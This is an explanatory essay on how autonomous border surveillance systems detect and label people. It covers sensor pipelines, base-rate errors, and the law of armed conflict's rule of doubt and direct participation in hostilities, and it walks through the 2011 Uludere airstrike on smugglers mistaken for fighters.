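# How an autonomous border surveillance system should handle ambiguous civilians

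## How a surveillance system turns movement into an alert

An autonomous border surveillance system is a network of radars, cameras, ground sensors and drones whose software detects people and vehicles in the data and alerts border guards or soldiers. States buy these systems because borders are long and mostly empty, and people are bad at watching empty ground. In 2006 the governor of Texas spent $5 million on border cameras and invited the public to monitor the footage online, but visits to the website fell steadily over the next three years, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled watch towers set to proliferate along the border*.

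Alerts matter more and are harder to get right along a contested border, meaning a border or ceasefire line where armed forces expect attack and civilians are also present. Many of the people there are ambiguous civilians, meaning that the available evidence does not establish whether they are fighters or harmless. Deciding how a system should handle them means deciding what it should report, what it should leave undecided, and when it should call on a human. Those decisions depend on what the equipment can establish.

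### From movement to cue

When a person walks through a valley at night, a radar or a ground sensor usually detects them first. The radar registers that something has moved and where. Ground sensors on the US–Mexico border pick up footsteps, according to The Marshall Project (2026), an American news organisation that covers criminal justice. Neither device reveals much about what moved, and a cow can set off both.

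A camera then has to turn to the right spot. The fullest public accounts of this step come from the United States, where Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which includes the Border Patrol, runs hundreds of towers. San Marcos Corridor News' *CBP’s Autonomous Surveillance Towers Declared A Program Of Record* reprints CBP's description of the process, in which the radar detects movement, the tower points a camera at the location, and algorithms search the image for "items of interest, such as people or vehicles". In The Markup's *The Future of Border Patrol* (2024), Dave Maass of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, recalls two decades of plans for ground sensors that would trigger cameras, which "never seemed to work". Towers from the defence company Anduril then added computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, and other vendors have been trying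 to catch up.

The software classifies whatever the camera has found as an animal, vehicle or person. Distance limits its accuracy. Company materials that EFF cites put the Anduril tower's detection range at 1.7 miles for a person and 2.2 miles for a vehicle. Telling a rifle from a walking stick takes a far more detailed image than detection does, so it works only at shorter range.

Another piece of software, the tracker, links successive detections into a track, the system's continuous record of one moving person, group or vehicle. According to EFF, the maker of CBP's truck-mounted units advertises that they follow up to 500 objects at once. But tracks can break or merge. If a walker passes behind a ridge and reappears, the tracker may start a second track and record one person as two. If five walkers bunch together, it may record them as one.

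Finally, the system sends the operator a cue, an alert that directs a person or another sensor to a track. The operator decides what happens next. CBP leaves "the final determination" to its agents, including whether the item poses a threat. The amount of information they have varies. Defense One reports that in March 2026 the contractor GDIT presented a tower that does its image recognition on site and so need not send full-quality video to human monitors. That saves bandwidth, but it may also leave the operator with only a label, a location and a few frames. The operator's decision about the walker in the valley would then depend heavily on the label.

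### Person, activity, legal status

People tend to use that word without separating three questions: whether the object is a person, what the person is doing, and what the person's legal status is.

Sensors are well suited to detecting whether a moving object is a person, based on its shape, heat and gait. Fog, long range or crawling can cause errors, but a better lens or a closer drone can correct them.

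Sensors can only partly determine what a person is doing. A track gives speed, direction and stops, and a good image can show a load or a long thin object. Purpose is harder to determine, because a man who kneels beside a fence for two minutes may be laying a mine, cutting the wire or tying his boot, and all three look alike on radar.

Sensors cannot observe legal status directly, because it is not a physical property. Under the law of armed conflict, whether someone is a fighter or a civilian depends on whether they belong to an armed force or group or are taking part in the fighting. Whether someone is a refugee depends on what they fled, and whether a sack of tea is contraband depends on whether anyone paid duty on it. Sensors can supply evidence of status, and a column of uniformed men with machine guns is strong evidence that they are fighters. Most tracks on a contested border offer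 nothing so clear, and any statement about status is then an inference that a person or software has made from activity.

Vendors mix observations with conclusions. Mike Wagner, a GDIT vice president, told Defense One that the models in its tower had learned to distinguish a cow, a person, a person with a long rifle, and a person with a backpack "full of potential contraband". A camera can show the backpack, and perhaps that it is full, but "contraband" adds a guess about the contents and a judgment under customs law. CBP's planned software for combining its sensor feeds carries a similar risk. It will classify detections as "potential threats or items of interest", according to GAO's *DHS Annual Assessment*, a yearly review by the audit office of the US Congress. An operator can check an observation such as "person on foot, heading north" against the picture, but can't judge whether the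 label "potential threat" is justified unless the system also shows the observations behind it.

### Why outward signs overlap

The mountains between Iran and Iraq are a good place to test whether people who move at night, in groups, with heavy loads and away from roads are probably fighters when a system finds all of these signs together. Kurdish porters, whom Kurds call kolbars ("those who carry on their back"), bring goods over these mountains into Iran. The UK Home Office's *Country policy and information note* (2025) gives estimates of 80,000 to 300,000 porters. It finds that most carry goods such as food, clothing and appliances, and that porters rarely smuggle weapons. Armed groups use the same mountains. Reuters' *Armed Kurdish groups sought to cross into Iran from Iraq, sources say* (2026) cites three anonymous sources, including a senior Iranian official, who said armed Kurdish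 separatists tried to enter Iran from Iraq in January 2026. PJAK, a Kurdish armed group, keeps mobile guerrilla units on the Iranian side, according to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet.

The porters match the profile on every sign. Human Rights Watch (2024), which interviewed 13 survivors, witnesses and relatives, describes loads of 25 to 50 kilograms, mountain routes that average about 10 kilometres, and mules and horses in some parties. One man's brother-in-law was on his way home at around 1 a.m. when Iranian forces shot him. Another witness said the security forces falsely accused a gathering of about 2,000 porters of smuggling weapons in autumn 2023. Both porters and fighters avoid the roads, porters because of customs posts and fighters because of patrols.

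Direction of travel does not separate civilians from fighters either. Porters and infiltrating fighters both walk from Iraq into Iran. Refugees cross from Iran into Iraq, such as a man from the border district of Sardasht who told New Lines Magazine "I was forced to escape from my own country". Fighters also cross into Iraq, and the same magazine visited a secret mountain base there whose occupants had all crossed clandestinely.

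Age and sex help less than one might expect. Shafaq News' *The shadow on the slope* found men in their fifties and a woman in her sixties among the porters, and the Home Office cites an academic who observed that some women dress as men to avoid assault. In the January case, Reuters' sources said Turkish intelligence had warned Iran's Revolutionary Guards, so the knowledge that these walkers were fighters came from outside the valley.

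The same pattern occurs outside the Kurdish mountains. RNZ (2023) reported that large groups of Ethiopian migrants, many of them women and children, crossed at night from Yemen, a country at war, into Saudi Arabia. On other borders, the person crossing may be a resident visiting relatives, a herder, or a defector trying to surrender.

A person carrying a rifle near the border may be a civilian with an ordinary reason to have it. On 20 May 1997, in Redford, Texas, four US Marines spotted Esequiel Hernández, a high-school student, grazing his goats near the river. The Marines were there to watch for drug runners and report them to the Border Patrol, according to The Texas Observer (1997). Hernández carried an old .22 rifle from his grandfather, and The Intercept (2018) reports that wild dogs had recently been harassing the herd. He fired the rifle twice at some bushes that evening, and one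 of the Marines later shot and killed him.

A congressional investigation found that nobody had told the Marines that innocent people in the area often carried weapons, or that Hernández regularly brought his goats to that crossing, as Monte Paulsen reported in the *Austin Chronicle*. The investigation also faulted the Marines' lack of training. With a sharper image, the Marines would have seen the rifle more clearly, but they still wouldn't have known how many people around Redford carry one. Hernández's gun was little evidence of a threat because armed men there were usually not dangerous.

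### False alarms, misses and base rates

A false alarm is an alert with nothing relevant behind it, and a miss is a relevant person or event that raised no alert. Both depend on the category sought. A farmer who triggers a "person" alert is a correct detection, but the same farmer is a false alarm under a "fighter" alert, so an error rate measured for detecting people doesn't apply to identifying fighters. Operators can also cause misses. The Markup found that CBP has complained to contractors that agents miss too many crossings because they spend long shifts in front of computers.

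The base rate is the share of all tracks that belong to the category sought, and precision is the share of alerts that are correct. If a sector produces 10,000 tracks and 20 of them are armed fighters, the base rate is 0.2%. In this example, a good classifier catches 95% of the fighters and wrongly flags 2% of the other tracks.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed fighters | 19 | 1 | 20 |
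| All other tracks | about 200 | about 9,780 | 9,980 |
| Total | about 219 | about 9,781 | 10,000 |

The system raises about 219 alerts, and 19 of them are right. Precision is about 9%. In general, with base rate *b*, catch rate *c* and false-alarm rate *f*,

precision = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*),

which here is 0.0019 / (0.0019 + 0.01996), or 0.087.

A vendor could truthfully call this classifier 98% accurate, since it labels about 9,800 of the 10,000 tracks correctly, but a system that never raised an alert would be 99.8% accurate. Catching every fighter would barely help the operator, because only 20 of 220 alerts, still 9%, would be right. Reducing false alarms would help more. If the false-alarm rate were 0.2% instead of 2%, about half the alerts would be right. The same would be true if there were 200 fighters instead of 20, so alerts from the same system with the same settings can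 deserve some trust in one valley during an offensive and very little in the next valley or the following month.

A track that triggers an alert has a 9% chance of being a fighter, more than forty times the 0.2% chance for a track picked at random. That is a sound reason to turn a second camera or send up a drone, but a very poor reason to shoot. Testing should determine where to set the alert threshold and whether the system's stated confidence matches its results. In this sector, a cue that reads "armed fighter" would be wrong ten times out of eleven, while one that reads "person, long object, moving with four others" could be right nearly every time on the same evidence.

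Spreading the errors evenly makes the classifier in the example look better than it would in practice, where errors would fall on the people who look most like fighters. If 1,000 of the harmless tracks are porters walking at night and 150 of the 200 false alarms land on them, a porter has a 15% chance of a false alarm on each trip, compared with about 0.6% for all other harmless tracks. Porters also cross repeatedly, because they depend on the border for a living. Even at a uniform 2% rate, someone who makes 100 crossings has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm, if each crossing is independent.

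### Where a wrong cue leads

A surveillance system of this kind does not fire weapons, but a wrong cue can lead the people who receive it to shoot. Iranian border guards have needed little prompting. Hengaw's *Young Kurdish kolbar shot dead by Iranian border guards near Sarvabad* (2026) reports that guards opened fire without warning on a group of kolbars near the village of Dareli in the early hours of 15 July 2026, killing 28-year-old Zanyar Irannezhad. Hengaw, a Kurdish human rights organisation, counted 25 kolbars killed and 34 injured under fire in 2025, as reported by Rudaw (2026). Guards did this whether or not a machine had alerted them. An automated cue that read "armed group" would go to the same guards and give them a reason to shoot.

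Detention is the more common outcome, and a mistaken label can stay with a person in detention. According to the Home Office, Iran executed a kolbar in 2023 on suspicion of belonging to a Kurdish political party. In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security decided that a CBP system that distinguishes people, animals and vehicles does not affect anyone's rights, because an agent reviews the output. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* responds that the whole purpose of the tool is to set off events that lead agents to find and detain people. This is a strong objection because human review, though very important, comes after the software has chosen whom the agent looks at.

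That choice can also cause the system to miss people who need help. Colleen Putzel-Kavanaugh of the Migration Policy Institute, a research organisation, told The Markup that remote towers have helped the Border Patrol rescue migrants who were hurt, ill or dehydrated. A system tuned only to find threats would do this badly. A person who collapses stops moving, so a radar that detects movement may lose them. An operator watching for fighters may then treat a track that ends in the middle of a hillside as one less thing to check.

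## The rule of doubt in the law of armed conflict

Soldiers who receive a cue about an ambiguous civilian may have to act before anyone knows who the person is. The law of armed conflict addresses this with the rule of doubt, set out in Article 50(1) of the 1977 *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (Additional Protocol I). If there is doubt whether someone is a civilian, "that person shall be considered to be a civilian".

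Article 52(3) contains a similar rule for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. If soldiers doubt whether the enemy is using such an object for military action, they must presume that it is not. On a mountain border, this rule protects a shepherd's hut or a pickup truck. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes how a weapon set to strike utility trucks taken over by enemy soldiers could easily hit similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

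### The duty to verify

Article 57 of the Protocol requires armed forces to find out more about a target before they attack it. Its first paragraph requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations. Under its second, anyone who plans or orders an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is lawful. *Precautions under the Law Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* (Quéguiner, 2006) uses the article as its main source for the precautions an attacker must take.

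"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances. According to *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), a commander may take into account the danger to troops sent to look and the other demands on a scarce drone. The ICRC's original draft would have required commanders to ensure that every target was military, but the states negotiating the treaty thought this unrealistic. A commander who checks properly and still makes a mistake has therefore not broken the rule.

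Sari divides verification into four steps. Suppose a commander receives a cue about a man with a long object walking towards an outpost. The commander must first gather information about him, perhaps by sending a drone or phoning the nearest village. The commander must then assess how reliable that information is and decide whether the man is legally a target. Finally, before anyone fires, the commander must confirm that the man in the sights is the man the information describes.

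That last step is easy to get wrong when the system loses track of a person. Norway's military manual requires soldiers to identify a person again if they lose sight of him. Denmark's manual calls for several types of information, preferably independent, so three cues from the same classifier would count for little more than one.

The duty also applies to each person individually. Even if every armed infiltrator in a valley is a lawful target, that does not establish that a particular person walking there is an infiltrator. Sari cites the appeals judges of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, who refused to accept that the character of a zone made attacks there lawful. Armies nevertheless sometimes treat a person's location as evidence of hostility, as Israeli forces have done along a line in Gaza.

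### "Considered" or "presumed"

The Protocol uses different words for its defaults. Article 45(1) provides that a captured person who took part in hostilities "shall be presumed" to be a prisoner of war if, for example, he claims that status, while Article 50(1) uses "considered". The choice was deliberate, and the French text reflects it, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Presumption of Civilian Status in Cases of Doubt* (2025), by the legal scholars Mina Radončić and Ash Stanley-Ryan.

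The rule of doubt can be read as a presumption that everyone is a civilian until some information points the other way. The words "considered in case of doubt" can also be read more narrowly, as a rule that applies only when an attacker has weighed the information and is still unsure. Under both readings, a walker about whom nobody knows anything is a civilian. The readings differ when a soldier feels no doubt because he never asked whether the person was a civilian. A presumption would require him to have positive evidence that the person was not, whereas on the narrower reading he has broken only the separate duty to verify.

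The wording matters most to states that have joined the treaty, and the United States, Israel and Turkey have not. They are bound only if the rule is also customary law, which states follow because they accept it as a legal obligation. Custom also matters in wars against armed groups, because Article 50(1) covers wars between states and Additional Protocol II, the companion treaty for wars against armed groups, has no equivalent. Radončić and Stanley-Ryan conclude that states generally accept a customary rule of doubt but do not agree on its scope. The ICRC's study of customary law describes the rule modestly, as a duty to make "a careful assessment" when in doubt.

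The United Kingdom accepted the treaty in 1998 with a declaration that narrows the rule. In the British view it applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed the information reasonably available, and it does not override the commander's duty to protect his own troops.

The American position has changed. In the first edition of its Law of War Manual, published in 2015, the Defense Department denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. Other accounts from the same period were more protective. For example, *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) says the law presumes that people who appear to be civilians are not targets unless they take part in the fighting. In July 2023 the department revised the manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.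 Radončić and Stanley-Ryan report that critics thought this went further than customary law requires and could severely constrain American forces.

The revised American manual also rules out attacks based on "mere speculation", and under it, being a man of military age is not enough to justify an attack. A border surveillance system can often establish little more than a person's sex and approximate age. A track labelled "adult male, on foot, at night" would therefore not justify an attack under the manual.

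### How much doubt is too much

States also disagree about how certain an attacker must be. Sari collects the main positions.

| Source | When an attack may go ahead |
|---|---|
| ICRC commentary on the Protocol | Not even slight doubt remains; otherwise the attacker must seek more information |
| United Kingdom | No substantial doubt remains |
| Norway | The target is more likely than not to be lawful |
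| France and Spain | The attacker has reasonable certainty |
| United States | The attacker believes honestly and in good faith that the target is lawful |

Many lawyers reject the ICRC commentary's standard because intelligence in war is rarely complete. Only Norway's standard translates easily into a number (over 50%). The disagreement matters little for a single cue in a quiet area. In the earlier worked example, only 9% of the "fighter" alerts were right, too few to meet any standard in the table. Even with one-tenth as many false alarms, only 49% would be right, and Norway's standard would still forbid an attack based on the alert alone.

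The choice of standard starts to matter when the evidence is stronger. If a second sensor and a report from a village raise the probability to 80%, an attack would meet Norway's standard but not the ICRC commentary's. Neither France nor Spain has specified in figures whether "reasonable certainty" allows one error in five.

Sari thinks the required certainty should depend on the military advantage at stake and the danger of misidentifying someone, so he considers the search for a fixed threshold a mistake. This makes sense on a border, where soldiers have little time if twenty men are running at an outpost but lose almost nothing by watching a lone walker three kilometres away for another ten minutes. Surveillance equipment makes waiting easier, so a commander who has it has less excuse to act on weak evidence.

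### When a civilian loses protection

A civilian can become a lawful target without joining an armed force. Article 51(3) protects civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", but the treaty does not define direct participation. The ICRC held five meetings between 2003 and 2008 to clarify it, each with 40 to 50 legal experts. Grimal and Pollard (2020), in *“Embodied AI” and the Direct Participation in Hostilities*, recount that the experts could not agree, so the ICRC published guidance on its own authority. The guidance, *Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009), is influential but does not bind states. An act counts as direct participation only if it meets all of these criteria:

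- **Threshold of harm:** the act is likely to harm the military operations or capacity of a party to the conflict, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects from direct attack.
- **Direct causation:** the act causes that harm directly, or is an integral part of a coordinated military operation that does.
- **Belligerent nexus:** the purpose of the act is to support one party to the conflict by harming another.

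A smuggler who carries fuel over a border to sell it meets none of the criteria for direct participation in hostilities. The state loses tax revenue, which is not military harm, and the smuggler is working for himself. If he sells the fuel to an armed group, he may help it fight, but the link is indirect because the group still has to fill its vehicles and mount an attack before anyone comes to harm. That could change if he delivered fuel to the group's vehicles in the middle of a battle. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood (2025) accepts that carrying supplies to combat units can amount to direct participation.

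A smuggler who carries weapons for an armed group is a harder case, because he adds to its military capacity and may want it to win. The ICRC guidance still treats weapons smuggling outside a specific military operation as too remote from the harm to count as direct participation in hostilities. Driving ammunition to a firing position that is in use does count. A smuggler carrying rifles might therefore be a protected civilian on a mountain path but a lawful target on the last kilometre to the front. Many military lawyers think this protects smugglers too much.

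The crate itself has no such protection. The ICRC regards enemy weapons as military objectives by their nature, so an army that had verified the contents could attack the shipment. The army would have to count the smuggler's expected death as civilian harm, and the attack would be unlawful if that harm were excessive in relation to the military advantage.

Whether a paid lookout is taking a direct part in hostilities depends on who is paying him and why. A man who phones a smuggling ring when a customs patrol approaches is helping a business avoid the police. If he tells fighters lying in ambush that the patrol has entered the valley, he is taking a direct part in hostilities. Under the ICRC guidance, this is clearly so even if the ambush has several lookouts and could succeed without him. On camera, both cases would look like a man sitting on a ridge with a phone.

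An armed herder who carries a rifle against wolves or thieves remains a civilian. If he shoots at soldiers to help an armed group, he becomes a lawful target for as long as he takes part. If he mistakes the soldiers for thieves and fires to protect his animals, his act lacks the belligerent nexus that would make him a lawful target, though the soldiers may still defend themselves. The legal scholar Yoram Dinstein argued that when someone bears arms in a conflict zone, enemy soldiers "can hardly be blamed" for misreading the situation and shooting back. Herders and soldiers both have reason to want any surveillance system to include data on which valleys have armed herders.

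The guidance restricts direct participation to specific acts. A civilian who has repeatedly fought is still protected between fights, partly because soldiers could not reliably establish what he had done before or meant to do next. A system that stores faces or routes makes it tempting to target people for their past conduct. If it flags a man because he walked with an armed party last month, the flag may be a good reason to watch him, but under the guidance it would not make him a target now. The exception is someone whose lasting role in an armed group is to fight, whom the guidance treats as a member of that group and no longer as a civilian.

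### Doubt about what a civilian is doing

Soldiers may doubt whether a man on a ridge belongs to an armed force, or they may know he is a local civilian but doubt whether he is guiding an ambush. The ICRC applies the rule of doubt to both cases. The Tallinn Manual, a guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, records a split among its experts over whether the rule covers doubt about conduct.

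In an article on whether future civilian robots could take part in hostilities, Grimal and Pollard reject the ICRC's reading and side with Michael Schmitt and William Boothby, two military lawyers who attended the ICRC's meetings. On this view, soldiers must treat a person of unknown status as a civilian, but the law does not require them to give the same benefit of the doubt to a civilian they suspect of participating. Schmitt would go further and let the attacker presume participation in doubtful cases. The argument for placing the risk on civilians is that soldiers cannot avoid the battlefield, while civilians can usually stay away from places where their behaviour looks suspicious, and a rule that rewarded them for staying away would keep more of them safe.

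The ICRC's defenders reply that civilians attract suspicion for reasons they do not control. Nils Melzer, who wrote the guidance, points to people who raise doubts merely because of where they are, such as those approaching a checkpoint. Grimal and Pollard concede that civilians cannot always leave.

On a contested border, the argument for shifting the risk is weak because people often cannot stay away. Kurdish porters cross the mountains to earn a living, and a herder's pasture may lie beside the fence. The system's errors weaken the argument further. In the earlier example, porters walking at night were far more likely than other people to trigger a false "fighter" alert, so a rule that let soldiers act on suspicion would put most of the risk on those porters. Grimal and Pollard do accept that surrendering or seeking refuge can never be direct participation, but this would protect defectors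 and refugees only if soldiers could recognize those acts.

### Why crime alone does not remove protection

Smuggling is a crime almost everywhere, and states may arrest and punish smugglers. It does not make them lawful targets, because civilians lose their protection from attack by taking part in hostilities, not by breaking the law. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base during a war. Cameras on the base fence would record the same theft whatever his purpose, but his protection depends on it. He remains protected if he plans to sell the weapons for his own profit, while soldiers may attack him during the theft if he is stealing them to help the enemy.

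The ICRC guidance adds that conduct outside an armed conflict is never direct participation, and that much of what people do during one is not part of the hostilities. In 2011, a Turkish air strike near Uludere killed smugglers whom the armed forces had mistaken for fighters. Correctly identifying their cargo as contraband would not have justified the strike.

Since it began attacking boats it accuses of carrying drugs, the United States has disputed how far this principle applies. On 2 September 2025, American forces destroyed a speedboat in the Caribbean and killed 11 people. President Trump described them as members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. By the end of 2025, strikes in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific had killed more than 100 people.

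The administration argues that the crews belong to an enemy force. In a notice to Congress that became public in early October 2025, it declared that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels it had designated as terrorist organisations, and it called the crews "unlawful combatants". It treats the drug trade as an armed attack because of the number of Americans killed by drugs. According to press accounts of a classified Justice Department opinion, government lawyers also argued that drug sales pay for the cartels' violence against allied states, which would make the cargo a lawful target.

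Critics reject the first step because an armed conflict with a non-state group requires sustained fighting against an organised armed force, and the cartels were not fighting the American military. On this view, only policing rules applied, and the navy or coast guard should have stopped the boats and arrested the crews, as they had done for decades. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said in October 2025 that the strikes violated human rights law.

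Even if there were an armed conflict, a man steering a drug boat would not meet the ICRC's criteria. The drugs reach users through a long chain of sellers, so the harm is indirect, and the purpose of the trip is profit. The claim about funding would at most make the cocaine a target, like the rifles in the smuggler's crate, and the attacker would still have to count the crew as civilians. The administration can answer that the crew are members of the enemy group, so the criteria for civilians do not apply to them. It would then need evidence about each man, because a boat's speed, route and cargo do not show whether he is a member or someone the cartel hired for one trip.

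In the attack of 2 September, two men survived the first missile and were holding on to the wreckage when American forces fired again and killed them. The law protects shipwrecked people who have stopped fighting, even if they are enemy combatants, so the second strike is hard to defend even on the administration's own theory. Defenders of the strike argued that the wreck was still a lawful target because it might have held drugs that the survivors or other smugglers could recover.

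The Senate narrowly voted down resolutions in October and November 2025 that would have limited the President's power to continue such operations. In January 2026, relatives of two Trinidadian men who died in an October strike sued the US government in federal court in Massachusetts.

### Policing rules on the same border

Soldiers who stop smugglers are doing police work, so stricter rules govern their use of force. The UN's *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials* (1990) is the usual reference. Officers may use force only when necessary, after trying other methods where they can. Force must be in proportion to the threat and the offence. They may shoot only to stop a grave danger, such as an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and may kill intentionally only when nothing else will protect life. They should normally identify themselves and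 give a warning before shooting.

"Proportionality" has different meanings in the law of policing and the law of armed conflict. In policing it protects the suspect, so shooting a man to stop him smuggling tea over a mountain is disproportionate even if the officer is certain that he is smuggling it. In armed conflict it protects bystanders by limiting the civilian harm that an attack on a lawful target may cause. It does not protect the target himself, so a soldier may shoot an enemy fighter who is asleep.

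The ICRC's *International Humanitarian Law and the challenges of contemporary armed conflicts in 2015* (2015) observes that armed forces increasingly do both combat and law enforcement. One border post can switch between them within hours. If fighters fire mortars at the post at 10 p.m., its soldiers may shoot back to kill under the law of armed conflict. If the same camera picks up forty porters with mules on a nearby path at 1 a.m., the soldiers may order them to stop and may arrest them, but may not open fire just because they run away. If two men among the porters then start shooting at the post, those two are lawful targets, but the other thirty-eight are still civilians.

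In areas without an armed conflict only policing rules apply. That was the position in Redford when a Marine shot Esequiel Hernández.

The choice of rules therefore depends on who the person is and what he is doing, which the sensors often cannot establish. In that case, the rule of doubt requires soldiers to consider him a civilian. If nothing indicates that he is taking part in hostilities, they must treat him as police would treat a suspect. The guards near Dareli reportedly failed to do this when they opened fire on porters without warning.

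### Whether the rules reach a system that only alerts

The Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", so a surveillance system that wrongly labels a farmer "armed fighter" has not attacked anyone. Lawyers who write about autonomous weapons usually leave such systems aside. The ICRC excludes tools that only support human decisions from the scope of its paper, and Sari separates them from weapons because they do not apply force themselves. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons concerns systems that select and engage targets.

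The verification duty closes much of this gap because it covers the information people use to plan an attack. In Sari's account, verification begins when a sensor first discovers something, though discovery alone never establishes that the thing is a lawful target. The American manual lists reviewing the accuracy and reliability of supporting information as the first precaution. A commander who plans a strike on the basis of a cue must know how often such cues are wrong in that sector, and the people who run the system must be able to tell him. The obligation falls on people, but the equipment can make it easy or impossible to meet. If each cue comes with the image, the time of the last sighting and the system's error rate for that valley, the commander can judge how much to rely on the label.

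Article 57's requirement of constant care is broader because it covers military operations in general. Running sensors to find enemy fighters is arguably such an operation, even when nobody plans an attack. Article 36 also requires states to check whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" could breach the law. It is debatable whether a camera network counts as one, but the case is stronger if the network routinely supplies targets to artillery.

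A good surveillance system also raises the standard its owner has to meet. The law judges a commander on the information reasonably available at the time. Wood applies this to wounded soldiers. Infantry clearing a trench can see that a man is too badly wounded to fight and must spare him, while a pilot overhead often cannot know. On a border, if cameras have recorded the same man with the same goats every evening for a month, the commander has that information and could not reasonably claim to have seen only an unknown figure near the fence.

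### What a machine may conclude about a person

Wood and the ICRC disagree about how much a machine can do with this information. Wood argues that the principle of distinction, which requires attackers to tell fighters from civilians, governs attacks and does not settle whether a weapon is lawful in general. He thinks critics misread the principle when they argue, as they often do, that autonomous weapons are unlawful because they cannot make this distinction. A limited weapon may be lawful in one place and unlawful in another, and the commander who chooses to use it is responsible.

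Wood's main example is an enemy headquarters in a city. An autonomous drone would kill the soldiers inside and also a few cleaners, because it would mistake their mops for rifles. A bomb would kill everyone in the building. He argues that the target in both cases is the headquarters, that the civilian deaths are incidental, and that the commander must choose the drone because it kills fewer civilians.

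The argument is less convincing on an open hillside, where there is no headquarters. If a drone misidentifies a porter's stick as a rifle and attacks him, he is the only target, so his death is hard to call incidental to an attack on something else.

The ICRC takes nearly the opposite view of weapons aimed at people. In its paper, first published in October 2025 and reissued in 2026, it argues that judgments about status, conduct and intent cannot be reduced to numbers in a target profile. A soldier laying down his rifle to surrender and one about to raise it may look alike to a sensor. The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and notes that armed forces now use autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles and radars.

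An example in Sari helps explain why objects are easier. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that searches for enemy radars and dives into them, detects a radar by its emissions, which are also what make it a target. A person emits nothing that shows whether he is a fighter.

The two sides disagree less about ambiguous civilians than about weapons. Wood accepts that when nobody is fighting, neither machines nor soldiers can usually tell irregular fighters from civilians. He concludes that soldiers should often hold their fire until someone commits a hostile act. He thinks software can recognise some of these acts, such as pointing a weapon at friendly troops, but admits it will struggle with others, such as keeping lookout or laying a bomb. His cautious option is to treat anyone whose status is in doubt as a civilian until there is conclusive evidence of direct participation in hostilities.

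A system that only alerts can follow this advice more easily than a weapon can, because it can report a suspicious act without deciding what it means. The alert "Man kneeling beside the road for four minutes, now walking away" gives the operator reason to have the spot checked for a bomb before the next patrol, without labeling the man a fighter. This also helps people who are trying to surrender. The ICRC notes that states disagree on what a white flag means. Belgium and France take it as surrender, while Canada and the United States take it as a wish to talk. An alert that reports a man holding up a white cloth is correct under either reading, and the operator can tell the soldiers to hold their fire while somebody finds out what he wants.

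## Uludere, 2011: smugglers on drone video taken for fighters

On the night of 28 December 2011, Turkish F-16 jets bombed a group of villagers walking home from Iraq with mules and smuggled goods. They killed 34 people, 17 of them children, according to Human Rights Watch's *Turkey: No Justice for Airstrike Victims*. The dead came from Gülyazı and Ortasu, two Kurdish villages in the Uludere district of south-eastern Turkey. Kurds call Ortasu Roboski, and the strike is known as both Uludere and Roboski. Soldiers had watched the group on live drone video for about three hours before the first bomb fell.

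The villagers were carrying diesel, tea and sugar. Fuel cost twice as much in Turkey as in Iraq, and the army usually left smugglers alone if they carried no weapons or drugs, as Adam Entous and Joe Parkinson (2012) reported in the Wall Street Journal. Fighters of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed group that has fought the Turkish state since the 1980s, crossed the same stretch of border.

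### The night, hour by hour

The armed forces were expecting an attack. Sedat Ergin's Hürriyet Daily News column *Intelligence assessment weakness at Uludere* reconstructs their thinking from the military prosecutor's decision. Turkey's National Intelligence Organisation (MİT) had reported more than once that the PKK was preparing a raid in the area and that one of its field leaders, Fehman Hüseyin, was moving about there. The evening's first images came from Haftanin, a part of Iraq surrounded by PKK camps.

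At 17:20 a Turkish drone picked up heat from what looked like three vehicles, 6 or 7 kilometres inside Iraq. Fifteen minutes later there appeared to be seven. According to Ergin, officers almost immediately leaned towards the view that the expected raid had begun. At about 18:15 some 20 people and pack animals reached the vehicles. Members of parliament who watched the recording afterwards timed this arrival a few minutes later and saw that the people had come from the Turkish side. Another group followed at 18:55. According to the members' account in bianet, a Turkish news site, the villagers spent about an hour loading their mules, and the first of them set off back the way they had come at 19:16.

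An American Predator drone filmed the group too. American officers in Ankara passed the sighting to their Turkish counterparts, who asked them to fly the drone elsewhere. The Turkish military kept watching with its own Israeli-made Heron drones.

The file reached General Hulusi Akar, second in command of the Turkish General Staff, between 19:20 and 19:30. The villagers had turned for home only minutes earlier, so officers must have started work on it while the mules were still by the trucks. Akar phoned his chief, General Necdet Özel, who was at a meeting of the National Security Council or just leaving it. Özel asked for the intelligence and a map, and the approval was final by about 20:00. It remained in place after 20:20, when the drone picked up another group with animals coming from the north, the direction of Turkey.

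Meanwhile, according to bianet's later timeline, the army fired five illumination shells and seven demolition shells between 19:28 and 20:21, 5 to 6 kilometres from the villagers. At 21:03 the villagers, who had heard that the road was closed, stopped near the border and waited. The drone's crew marked them with a laser, and the first bomb fell at 21:39, according to the prosecutor, though other timelines differ by a few minutes. A second bomb followed at 21:43. A third, at 22:02, hit people who had broken away northwards, and a fourth hit another group at 22:24.

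Villagers reached the site at about 23:00, but soldiers did not go. Local officers later told members of parliament that they had noticed something was wrong after 23:15 but stayed away for fear of clashes with the villagers. The villagers said some of the wounded died of blood loss or cold.

### Two readings of the same footage

In February 2012 the Turkish parliament's human rights commission watched about four of the recording's nine hours. Its members split along party lines over what they had seen.

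| On the video | Read as a PKK operation | Read as smuggling |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles waiting in a valley near PKK camps | The raid that MİT had warned of was starting | Traders had driven goods to a meeting point |
| A column heading for Turkey | The PKK used the path to stage attacks | Villagers had smuggled along the path for many years |
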